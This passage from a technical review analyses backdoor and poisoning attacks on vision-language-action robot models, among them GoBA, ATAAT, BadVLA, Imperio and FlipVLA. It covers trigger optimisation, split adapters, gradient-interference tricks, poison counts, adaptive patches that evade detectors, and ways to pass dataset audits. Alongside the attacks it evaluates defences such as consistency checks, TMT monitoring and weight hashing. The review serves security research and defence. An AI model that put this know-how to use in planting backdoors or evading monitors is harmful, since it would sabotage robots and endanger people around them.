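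The attack can still work in tasks that the poisoned demonstrations don't cover. The poisoned demonstrations for LIBERO-Spatial came from five of the ten tasks, and the new method completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials across all ten. It must therefore have succeeded in at least 72.8% of trials in the other five tasks, even if it never failed in the covered ones. In GoBA's own test at 1%, the trigger had worked only in the covered tasks.

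### A better trigger matters more than control of training

The new method differs from the older attacks by first optimising the trigger and then changing the training. Huang and colleagues freeze the victim model and use its gradients to adjust the cup's surface pattern, size and position. These adjustments are meant to draw the model's attention from the requested object to the cup, weaken its attention to the words that name that object, and move its output towards the attacker's actions.

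The attacker trains the model with two LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). Clean demonstrations update one adapter and poisoned demonstrations update the other, although both adapters affect the output for every image. This keeps the many clean demonstrations from overwriting what the model learned from the few poisoned ones. After training, the attacker merges both adapters into the model, so a user receives ordinary weights with no extra part that might look suspicious.

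Testing each change alone on OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Spatial gave these rates for completing the attacker's task:

| | Original trigger | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 7.6% (GoBA) | 68.8% |
| Special training | 20.4% | 86.4% |

With a shared adapter, optimising the trigger raised attack success by about 61 percentage points. Special training then added 17.6 points, or 12.8 when the trigger was not optimised. The top-left figure is only a rough reference because GoBA started from a different model, but this doesn't affect the comparison between 20.4% and 86.4%, where only the trigger changed. Most of the gain at 1% therefore came from optimising the trigger. Special training also protected normal behaviour, with clean success at 95.2% compared with 89.2% for the shared adapter.

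The 68.8% is nevertheless an optimistic estimate for an attacker who controls only the data. To optimise the trigger, Huang and colleagues needed gradients from the model that the victim was about to train. An outsider would have to use a surrogate model, which the study did not test. The full method also includes the two attention aims in its training loss, and Huang and colleagues don't state whether they removed these for the shared adapter. If they kept them, the shared-adapter result also depended on control of the loss.

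The physical experiment used π0.5 on a small six-jointed arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When an extra blue cup was on the table, the robot did what the attacker wanted and put it on a plate in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%). It failed the user's task in 72 of the 80. Without the cup, the robot completed 60% of its tasks, compared with 62.5% for an unpoisoned model. BackdoorVLA had a similar success rate of 50% on a physical arm with 4% poisoned data and ordinary training, but the robots, models and tasks differed. Huang and colleagues did not run the older attacks on their arm, so the physical result doesn't show what control of training added.

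### Gradient interference

Huang and colleagues separated the adapters because of gradient interference, a conflict between the weight changes that clean and poisoned data call for. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, consider it the main reason why simple poisoning fails on VLAs. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean demonstrations and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on poisoned ones, they measure the conflict by the cosine of the angle between the two:

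$$\mathrm{Sim}(\theta)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_b}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

When the cosine similarity between the gradients from clean and poisoned data is 1, both kinds of data push the weights in the same direction. At 0, a small step that helps the model learn one leaves the other unchanged, and at −1 they push in opposite directions. Conflict is likely when a poisoned scene looks almost the same as a clean one but requires a very different movement.

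The poisoning rate $\alpha$ determines how much the conflict matters. Ordinary training moves the weights by $-\eta\,[(1-\alpha)g_c+\alpha g_b]$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on poisoned data by

$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\big[\alpha\|g_b\|+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Sim}(\theta)\,\|g_c\|\big]$$

The model makes progress on the backdoor only when the expression in square brackets is positive. If the cosine between the poisoned and clean gradients is −0.4, the poisoned gradient must be at least 7.6 times as long as the clean one at a poisoning rate of 5%, and about 40 times as long at 1%.

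That condition is hard to meet early in training. As the model learns the clean tasks, the clean gradient shrinks, while the poisoned gradient stays large as long as the model gets the poisoned demonstrations wrong. Interference can therefore delay a backdoor without preventing it.

A negative cosine is also not a sign of failed training. Training settles where the combined gradient is zero, so that

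$$(1-\alpha)\,g_c=-\alpha\,g_b$$

Unless both gradients are zero at that point, they point in exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −1), even if the model performs well on both kinds of data.

Chen and colleagues measured a cosine of about −0.4 while training OpenVLA with an adapted version of BadVLA, and close to 0 with their own attack. Huang and colleagues found a milder conflict on OpenVLA-OFT. With one shared adapter, the average was −0.10 and 68% of the measurements were negative. With their full method, the average was +0.09 and 38% were negative. Both studies found that poisoned and clean data compete, but neither changed the cosine while holding everything else constant, so they can't show how much of an attack's failure the competition causes.

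An attacker who controls training can correct the conflict directly. For the adapter that learns the backdoor, Huang and colleagues start from the average of the clean and poisoned gradients and look for the nearest direction $d$ that satisfies

$$g_c\cdot d\ge0\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_b\cdot d\ge\beta\|g_b\|^2$$

The first condition prevents a small step from raising the clean loss, and the second, where $\beta$ is a positive constant, guarantees some progress on the backdoor. With this correction added to the two adapters, attack success rose from 74.6% to 78.6% and clean success from 89.4% to 92.2%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the four-point gain in attack success is close to the sampling error. An attacker who controls only the data can't make this correction, because they never see the gradients of the victim's training.

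### Avoiding the conflict through data or weights

ATAAT has one version for an attacker who can only supply data and another for one who can change the weights. The data-only version adds faint noise to the poisoned images, along with a visible trigger such as a yellow sticky note. The attacker computes the noise $\delta$ on a public image encoder by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\left|\cos(g_{\text{poisoned}},g_{\text{clean}})\right|$$

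The first term makes the encoder's features for the image resemble those of the attacker's target concept. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, makes the two gradients nearly orthogonal on the public encoder. The attacker hopes they will stay nearly orthogonal in the victim model, which trains on the images as usual.

The attack's success depends on which public encoder the attacker uses. On LIBERO-Spatial, the success rate was 83.5% with CLIP and 81.4% with SigLIP, two encoders trained to match images with text. It was 22.7% and 14.2% with two encoders trained on images alone. OpenVLA contains SigLIP but not CLIP, so the attacker did not need the victim's own encoder.

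Chen and colleagues write that the noise is needed only in training, and that the visible trigger alone is enough once the robot is running. It is unclear from their data why the model would respond to the trigger alone, because every poisoned training image contains both the trigger and the noise. They demonstrate the attack on a physical robot, where nobody could add such noise to the scene, but they give no success rates.

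The version with weight access starts from a finished model. Chen and colleagues run clean data through it, find neurons that hardly respond, and train only the weights that belong to those neurons, about 1.8% of the adjustable ones. If $M$ is 1 for these weights and 0 for all others, each update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(M\odot g_b)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weights that handle normal tasks don't change. According to Chen and colleagues, this perfectly preserves the model's abilities, but the mask can't guarantee that. A neuron that was quiet before training may respond to clean images afterwards and disturb the output. Clean success on LIBERO-Spatial was 78.1%, compared with 91.5% for an unpoisoned model.

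The table compares both versions with simpler attacks that Chen and colleagues adapted to the same level of access. BadNet is a classic attack that pairs a visible patch with the attacker's chosen output.

| Access | Attack | Clean success, Object | Attack success, Object | Clean success, Spatial | Attack success, Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | BadNet | 5.2% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
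| Data only | Adapted BadVLA | 16.1% | 12.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| Data only | ATAAT | 90.1% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| Weights | BadNet | 8.8% | 5.9% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Weights | Adapted BadVLA | 50.8% | 37.7% | 52.1% | 39.2% |
| Weights | ATAAT | 79.3% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 72.5% |

The data-only version had a poisoning rate of 5%, which Chen and colleagues translate into one to three demonstrations per task. It outperformed the version with weight access by 11 points on both suites. An attacker who controls the weights could also train the model on the data-only attacker's images, so weight access is not itself a disadvantage. The two versions also differ in the kind of trigger and the amount of poisoned data. The results still show that confining a backdoor to quiet neurons is not the best use of weight access.

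### Does simple poisoning fail?

The results for BadNet and adapted BadVLA conflict with most other studies. Chen and colleagues report that simple poisoning almost never produced the attacker's behaviour and left the robot unable to do its normal work. Their text gives BadNet a targeted success rate of 4.5% on LIBERO-Spatial, but their main table lists 0.8%, with 4.5% as the clean success rate. The attack failed on either figure. BackdoorVLA averaged 87.6% clean success on OpenVLA with 4% poisoned data and no noise optimisation. TabVLA's red dot and trigger word also worked with 4% poisoned data, and the posture trigger of Guo and colleagues worked with 10%.

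Attack success depends heavily on the type of trigger. When Li and colleagues used BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA with only a visible object as the trigger, attack success was 98.9% on LIBERO-Object and 79.3% on LIBERO-Spatial, but 17.9% on LIBERO-Long and 5.3% on LIBERO-Goal. With only a phrase as the trigger, success on LIBERO-Goal rose to 100%. Only the instruction distinguishes the tasks in that suite, so the model may have learned to choose its task mainly from the words. A visible trigger can therefore fail under ordinary poisoning, but it worked for Li and colleagues on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial, where Chen and colleagues found almost no effect at a slightly higher poisoning rate.

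Attacks could also succeed less often when the target behaviour is harder. Opening a gripper takes one command, whereas moving a cup to a plate takes a long series of correct movements. Chen and colleagues don't say exactly what the robot had to do for a trial to count as a success. If a single action was enough, their baselines should have done about as well as TabVLA. If the robot had to complete a whole task, BackdoorVLA and GoBA show that ordinary poisoning can achieve that too. The difficulty of the target also can't explain why robots failed their normal tasks with no trigger in view.

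How Chen and colleagues trained the baselines better explains that collapse. In their account of interference, clean gradients overwhelm poisoned ones, so the backdoor should fail while normal behaviour survives. This happened in their own test on LIBERO-Long when they removed the noise and kept the visible trigger. Attack success fell from 84.7% to 3.2%, but clean success stayed at 88.1%. That setup is essentially the BadNet attack, which had a clean success rate of about 5% in the main comparison. The suites differ, but LIBERO-Long is the hardest of the four, so it should have shown the larger collapse.

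The reported training loss points the same way. It ended at 1.68 for BadNet, compared with 0.12 for an unpoisoned model. Suppose a model could not see the trigger at all. It could still give the clean action a probability of 95% and the attacker's action 5%, to match their shares in the data. This would add at most

$$-0.95\ln0.95-0.05\ln0.05\approx0.20$$

to the loss, for a total of about 0.32. This assumes that the published figure is the usual average per action token. A final loss five times as high means that the model failed to learn even the clean 95% of its data, so something else probably went wrong in the training.

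Results for the other baseline, BadVLA, also depend on how Chen and colleagues set it up. In a separate test in which the robot had to pick up a black bowl, they report 95.1% clean success for BadVLA, and 93.2% attack success when the target was a red cup. Their main comparison used a version adapted to data-only access, in which the attacker doesn't control the loss. The original attack used that control to separate the features of clean and triggered images, so the adapted version's poor results are weak evidence about poisoning designed for ordinary training.

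BadVLA reports a similar collapse from ordinary poisoning with random actions. The randomness alone is unlikely to explain a total loss of clean success. Each experiment was a comparison for a new attack, and neither is good evidence that simple poisoning generally fails.

The 3.2% result on LIBERO-Long needs an explanation, because the backdoor failed even though the model kept its normal behaviour. BackdoorVLA's visible trigger also did poorly on that suite, so ATAAT gives some evidence that optimised noise can make a visible trigger work in a difficult suite.

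### The number or the share of poisoned demonstrations

All the rates above describe poison as a share of the dataset. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger datasets protect a model because the attacker has to contribute more poisoned data. But if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, a few poisoned demonstrations could be enough however large the dataset is.

The largest test of how much poisoned data is needed used language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough.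 The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data changed. But most of the clean data consisted of harmless requests, which don't contradict the backdoor. The closest clean counterparts to the poisoned examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, and their number always matched the number of poisoned examples. In robot data, extra clean demonstrations may show the same scene and task as the poisoned ones, and so counteract them more directly.

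In the Imperio experiment by Bühler and Schutera, three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones (0.9%) made SmolVLA fail every trial with the trigger word. But the number of clean episodes never changed, so the experiment can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned episodes or on their share of the training data. The tests of BackdoorVLA with 2%, 4% and 10% poisoned data have the same limitation.

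The two interpretations lead to very different estimates for a large dataset. If the share of poisoned data matters, an attacker who needs 1% of the LeRobot community collection of 22,900 episodes would have to poison 229 of them. If only the number matters, the attacker would need just three, or about 0.013% of the collection. The 229 is close to the 250 documents in the language experiments only by coincidence, since the study behind that figure found that the share doesn't matter.

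Episodes and documents are also not comparable units. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The LeRobot episodes average about 460 frames, and each frame can serve as a training example, so three episodes may supply well over a thousand examples. But in the Imperio data, the frames within a poisoned episode were copies of one image, so most of those examples added little new information.

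How long the operator trains may decide which interpretation is right. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If training takes $S$ steps with $B$ randomly drawn examples in each, the expected number of poisoned examples that the model sees is

$$P=\alpha SB$$

When training passes through the data once, $SB$ equals the size of the dataset and $P$ is the number of poisoned examples. Extra clean data lengthens training without reducing $P$. Robot developers often train for a fixed number of steps and go through a small dataset many times. In that case, extra clean data lowers $\alpha$ while $SB$ stays the same, so the model trains on poisoned examples less often. If three of 22,900 episodes were poisoned and training lasted as long as in the Imperio experiment, SmolVLA would train on poisoned examples about 70 times less often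 than in that experiment.

Training also samples the five poisoned demonstrations repeatedly, so the model receives more poisoned examples than that number suggests. When Huang and colleagues trained GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, they drew 400,000 examples in total. If all demonstrations were of similar length, about 4,000 of those examples would have come from the five poisoned ones.

Later training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this in language models, although the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison. In the robot experiments by Huang and colleagues, 5,000 more steps on clean data reduced attack success from 86.4% to 73.4%, and success without the trigger fell by five points. A backdoor planted through a public data pool would undergo such training whenever an operator fine-tunes the model.

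Large robot datasets also combine a wider variety of arms, cameras, rooms and instructions than the datasets in these experiments, so an attacker may need poisoned examples for each kind of robot. A trigger word could carry over between robots more easily than an object that looks different from every camera, but Imperio tested its word on only one arm and one task. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether their result holds at a larger scale. To test this, researchers would have to keep the poisoned episodes fixed and add clean ones, once with a fixed number of training steps and once with a number that grows with the dataset.

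## Defences against each kind of attacker

A defence protects only against attacks that use the kind of access it covers. A filter that masks adversarial patches in the camera image won't find a backdoor in the weights, and an audit of the demonstrations won't help if an attacker replaces the finished model file. Most of the tests below used attacks designed without the defence in mind, so they don't show how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

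### Comparing the camera image with the joint readings

A patch can change how the robot appears to the model, but it can't change the robot's joint angles, which separate sensors measure. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) use the joint readings to detect patches. They found that some patches from earlier attacks produce robot-like features where there is no robot, while others weaken the features of the real arm. Either way, the arm's position in the image features no longer matches the position given by the joint readings.

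The defence divides the image into the same cells as the encoder and takes four steps:

1. It calculates which cells the wrist, palm and gripper should occupy, using the joint angles, the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm and the camera's calibrated position.
2. It scores how robot-like each cell looks to the encoder. The operator first runs clean images through the encoder and records the typical features of robot cells and background cells. For a cell with features $z_k$, the score is $D_B(z_k)-D_R(z_k)$, where $D_R$ and $D_B$ are the distances from typical robot and background features, adjusted for normal variation. A softmax turns the scores into weights $w_k$ that sum to one.
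3. It measures the disagreement between image and joints. If $d_k$ is the distance from cell $k$ to the nearest cell where the arm should be, the disagreement is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}$$

4. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, it uses gradients to find the cells outside the arm that contribute most. It then stops the encoder from attending to them, one after another, until $D$ falls below the threshold or the number of hidden cells reaches a limit.

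To set the threshold without using any attack, Wang and colleagues pasted random noise patches into clean images and allowed alarms on at most 5% of them. With that threshold, the defence detected 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, and raised false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images.

These rates apply to single images. If errors were independent, a 1.7% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 97% of episodes with 200 images, so an operator couldn't stop the robot at every alarm. Hiding a few cells does much less harm than stopping. OpenVLA's average success rate without an attack was 68% with or without the defence. Under seven kinds of patch, the defence raised its success rate from 0–5% to 60–65%.

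The joint readings help detect attacks that use a picture of a second robot arm. Of the five image-only detectors that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, four did little better than guessing on OpenVLA, because the picture looks natural. The consistency check, which uses the joint readings, separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly. It also reacts when someone bumps the camera, and a turn of three degrees raised the score noticeably. This is useful for maintenance, but it means that an alarm doesn't prove an attack.

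On a physical WidowX arm running OpenVLA, the robot put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed 16 of them. Wang and colleagues call the method lightweight but do not report how much delay it adds to each control step. The check reuses features that the encoder already computes, but after an alarm the defence must compute gradients for 16 noisy copies of the image and run the encoder again for each cell it hides. The robot would therefore slow down during an attack.

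### What changes when the attacker knows the defence

Whoever designs a patch without knowing about a detector has no reason to avoid it. The patch may leave traces that it doesn't need in order to work, and the detector may rely on exactly those traces. Success against a fixed patch therefore shows that this patch is detectable, not that every effective patch must be. An adaptive attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and optimises again:

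$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal L(\delta)+\lambda\,D(\delta)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the original attack loss for patch $\delta$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. The defence holds if no value of $\lambda$ gives a patch that both disrupts the robot and stays below the threshold.

Wang and colleagues ran this test with an attacker who fully knows the detector, and also tried one who only keeps the features of the real arm intact. Both attacks started from the action-discrepancy loss of Wang, Han and colleagues. The patch worked but remained detectable when $\lambda$ was small. When $\lambda$ was large, it escaped detection but did hardly more harm than random noise. This result is the best evidence for any of the learned defences described here, because it suggests that this kind of patch has to disturb the model's view of the arm.

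The test covered one attack loss, on OpenVLA and LIBERO-Spatial, and a different loss might succeed where this one failed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could change how the model sees an object without changing how it sees the arm. The TRAP patch, which replaces the target in the robot's plan, may do this.

The defence could also be weak against patches on the robot's arm. In the placement tests, every patch lay at least one cell away from the robot. A robot-like pattern stuck to the arm would appear where the joint readings place the arm, and the fourth step never hides those cells. The VLA-Fool tests showed that patches on the arm can be very effective.

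The defence also depends on accurate joint readings and calibration. In their survey of embodied AI, Li, Zheng and colleagues list the sensors that measure a robot's own position as possible targets of attack. An attacker who can falsify those readings could hide a patch or cause constant alarms. The defence also cannot detect a trigger that is a real posture, as in State Backdoor, because the camera and joint readings agree.

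### Covering the patch or retraining the encoder

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for image regions that hold the model's attention for a long time when the robot's arm doesn't account for it. The defence tries up to nine ways of blurring or painting over each region. It picks the edit that best frees the model's attention and makes its next action more certain, then keeps it for up to 20 control steps. Against the action-discrepancy patch, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. With neither patch nor defence, the rate was 68.75%.

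The defence raised the average delay per control step from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Ordinary steps took about 263 milliseconds, but every twentieth step required a search that took 5.9 seconds. Objects and people near a physical robot would keep moving during the search. Li, Yin and colleagues warn in their survey that such delays can make a correct decision useless in a critical moment.

Average clean success hardly changed, at 67.5%, but on LIBERO-Long it fell from 50% to 30%, based on only 20 trials each (10 and 6 successes). Zhu and colleagues also tested harmless grey and scrambled patches in 60 trials each, and success on LIBERO-Long again fell, by 25 points, so the loss on long tasks is probably real. They tested only patches prepared in advance, not an attacker who adapts to the defence.

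Retraining the encoder avoids any delay, since the encoder keeps its size. Xu and colleagues, who designed the EDPA attack, keep a frozen copy $E_0$ of OpenVLA's image encoder and train a second copy $E$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2$$

where $v$ is a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the features of clean images. The second teaches the encoder to produce those same features when a patch is in view. During training, the defender keeps improving the patch against the current encoder and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder meets many different patches. The rest of the model doesn't change.

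The table gives failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Condition | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA patch | 100% | 65.8% |
| Action-discrepancy patch | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Direction patch | 97.4% | 61.4% |

Retraining the encoder almost eliminates the effect of random noise and slightly lowers the success rate without an attack, but optimised patches still make the robot fail most of its tasks. On LIBERO-Long, the failure rate with the EDPA patch was 91.2%.

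Xu and colleagues don't state whether they computed new test patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, the results apply to an attacker who has only the original encoder, and an attacker with the retrained encoder would probably do better. The patches used in training were also weaker than a determined attacker's, because each was optimized for at most 1,000 steps, whereas the EDPA attack may run for 50,000.

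Certified defences try to avoid this contest between attacker and defender by proving a result that holds for every patch within stated limits, including patches made with full knowledge of the defence. *CertVLA* (2026) applies this idea to robots. According to Wang and colleagues, it repeatedly covers parts of the image and checks whether the resulting actions agree, which means running the whole model several times and adds substantial computation.

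### Detecting a backdoor while the robot works

Patch defences look for a disturbance in the image, so they can miss a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary object such as a mug. *TMT* therefore monitors the model's internal activity. The defender needs to read the model's internal vectors and record episodes without the trigger, but doesn't need to know what the trigger is or have a clean copy of the model.

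The detector makes two checks each time the robot requests new actions. One covers the vectors $X$ that enter the language model. A small network $f$ learns from normal episodes to predict the difference between random noise and $X$, given a mixture of the two and a summary $c$ of the previous request. When the mixture contains no noise, the best prediction is $-X$, so the score

$$\frac{\|X+f(X,c)\|^2}{Nd}$$

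is small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones ($N$ is the number of vectors and $d$ their length). The other check covers the change from one layer of the model to the next. Another network learns to predict this change in normal episodes, and its largest errors form the score. Either check can raise the alarm.

In the main test, the detector learned from three LIBERO-Long tasks and monitored a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on the other seven. The rates are shares of whole episodes.

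| Backdoor | Detected | False alarms | Average delay after the trigger appeared | Detected by the input check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 requests | 100% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.28 requests | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 requests | 15.2% |

On unfamiliar tasks, the layer check accounted for nearly all the detection of GoBA and DropVLA. The detector monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers. To choose the pair, it must first detect a triggered episode on a familiar task and find where the model's activity was most unusual. The detection rates therefore apply only after the attacker has set off the backdoor once. Before that, a trigger on an unfamiliar task would probably go unnoticed unless the backdoor were as conspicuous as BadVLA.

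The BadVLA backdoor is easy to detect because it strongly separates triggered features from clean ones. TrustVLA, a detector for VLAs, caught every BadVLA episode. Against the GoBA backdoor, it caught only 18% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 51% of clean episodes. Success against one backdoor therefore doesn't show that a detector will work against another.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the GoBA trigger, a detector with the rates in the table would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. The detector doesn't change the robot's actions, so it doesn't reduce clean success by itself, but an operator who stopped the robot at every alarm would interrupt 8.6% of normal episodes.

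An alarm can also come too late. If each request returns eight actions, as in the original DropVLA experiments, a delay of 5.68 requests is about 45 actions. The gripper opens almost at once, so the object would already have fallen by then. The computing delay is small by comparison, at 3.35 milliseconds per request for the input check, though *TMT* does not report how long the layer check takes.

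On a physical arm running π0.5, the detector caught every GoBA episode on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. An older general-purpose anomaly detector did the same, so this test was too easy to show the new method's value. The paper describes its main comparison as post-hoc, so a new test with all settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor. The defender runs the same scene with and without the trigger, then trains the model to act in both cases as it did without the trigger. Task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and task success without it changed by at most 2.2 points. The defender must know the trigger well enough to reproduce it, so this method can only be used after the trigger has been discovered.

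The experiments included no adaptive attacker. An attacker who controls training could add a loss term that keeps the internal vectors close to normal, much as FlowHijack already keeps the robot's speed normal. An attacker who supplies only demonstrations would find it harder to adapt, but could still choose a very common object as the trigger and hope that it appears in the episodes the defender records as normal.

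### Checking demonstrations before training

An operator can also check training data for poison before using it. Bühler and Schutera, who ran the Imperio experiment, propose dataset audits and anomaly detection on the recorded movements as future work, but they tested neither. Published poisoning attacks give some idea of what such checks could find.

| Poison | What is unusual in the recording | Would a simple check find it? |
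|---|---|---|
| Imperio | One camera frame and one joint target, repeated throughout | Yes |
| DropVLA | The command opens the gripper, but later images still show it holding the object | Probably |
| BackdoorVLA | The actions come from a different recording | Probably, if the images still show the original movement |
| SilentDrift | Small, smooth offsets | Probably not, if they are smaller than the arm's normal error |
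| GoBA | The robot competently moves the wrong object | Only by comparing the video with the instruction |

Even a crude test would catch Imperio's poison. Real camera images differ slightly from frame to frame because of sensor noise, and an arm that picks up a brick can't have the same target for 15 seconds. The copied joint readings would probably expose the poison too, because they show that the arm never moves towards the commanded position. Comparing commands with later movements should also find other poisons in which the attacker changed only the actions in a recording.

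An attacker who knows about the check can pass it with a little more work. For Imperio, they could record the arm actually moving to the fixed position and staying there. GoBA's operators already did the equivalent by steering the arm through the whole false task, so the images, joint readings and actions all agree. The results in *TMT* suggest that looking for unusual movement would not be enough. ReDiffuser, an anomaly detector that separated BadVLA episodes from clean ones perfectly, did only slightly better than chance on GoBA. That test was on robots in operation, but the false task is just as hard to detect in a dataset because it looks like competent work.

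To find such an episode, someone has to compare the robot's actions with the instruction. This is easiest in an operator's own dataset, where 49 other demonstrations may show the same task done correctly. A public pool often has no correct demonstrations of the same task to compare against, and it also contains honest mistakes. The work is still manageable at the present scale, since the 10.6 million frames in the LeRobot community collection amount to about 98 hours of video at 30 frames a second.

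Checking only a sample is much less effective against small amounts of poison. If a reviewer inspects a random share $q$ of the episodes and recognises every poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one of $k$ is about

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If an operator checks a random 10% of the episodes, the chance of picking at least one poisoned episode is 27% when the dataset contains three and almost 100% when it contains 230. How much an operator needs to check therefore depends on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned episodes or their share of the dataset, which is still an open question.

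If an operator finds a poisoned episode, provenance records that state who made each episode, when and on which robot let them remove everything else from the same source. If contributors also sign their files, nobody can alter the files later without invalidating the signature. A contractor who has permission to record can still sign poisoned episodes under their own name, but the records make them easier to trace, which may deter some people.

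### Checking the weights

For weight files, a publisher can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the file changes, and sign it with a private key. The robot then loads the file only if it matches the signed hash. This protects against changes during download and against an insider who swaps the file, provided the insider can't sign files or switch off the check. Because the signature verifies where the weights came from but not how the model behaves, it doesn't protect against a dishonest training service or publisher, who would sign the backdoored model as their own work.

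Memory faults happen after the file has loaded, so the robot has to check the weights again while it runs. A new hash of the weights in memory would reveal even one of FlipVLA's 68 flips. The check has to read every weight, which is 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. A graphics card that reads a terabyte a second would need at least 14 milliseconds for this, plus the time to compute the hash. An operator could spread the work over many control steps, but the robot would act on corrupted weights until the check reached them. If the check took a minute, a robot making six actions a second could take up to 360 actions on corrupted weights.

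Knowing how the check works helps an attacker much less against a cryptographic hash of the weights than against a learned detector. If the robot only adds up its weights, an attacker who knows this can choose bit flips that cancel out, but nobody has a practical way to change the weights without changing a modern cryptographic hash. The attacker would have to tamper with the checking program or the stored fingerprint instead, which they could realistically do if they can already run software on the same computer.

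### What secrecy of the weights protects

Xu and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much secrecy helps against patches. They made some EDPA patches with each victim's own encoder and others with the public base model behind that victim. The table shows average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | Patch from the public base model | Patch from the victim's own encoder |
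|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

After subtracting the effect of noise, the patch from the base model kept about half of its strength on OpenVLA, a third on OpenVLA-OFT and a sixth on π0. Keeping a fine-tuned copy private therefore weakens this attack considerably but doesn't stop it. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are less realistic, because Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. Better transfer attacks, such as those prepared on FastWAM, would reduce the benefit of keeping the copy private.

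Keeping the weights secret is more effective against bit flips, because an attacker needs an exact copy of the weights to choose which bits to flip. It doesn't stop query attacks such as the one in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, so an operator who wants to prevent those also has to restrict access to the model's outputs. Secrecy also doesn't stop attacks that use reworded instructions, badly placed objects or poisoned demonstrations, and it doesn't protect against a dishonest training service, which already has the weights.

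Secrecy can weaken the other defences when the model's internals are also hidden from its operator. The consistency check needs the encoder's features, RECLAIM needs the model's attention, and TMT needs the vectors inside the language model. A customer who receives only actions from a supplier's server can't run any of these defences and has to rely on the supplier to run them.

### Limits on speed and force

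A limit in the robot's controller, such as a maximum speed, applies to every command, whatever access the attacker used to produce it. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the maximum speed cuts that energy to a quarter. Such a limit can make a wild movement less dangerous, but many of the attacks don't need wild movements. FlowHijack trains the robot to miss at its normal speed, and DropVLA only opens the gripper. In a physical demonstration of GoBA in *TMT*, the user asked for a carrot, and the sight of an eggplant made the robot pick up a knife and carry it to the middle of the workspace, which a robot can do slowly and gently.
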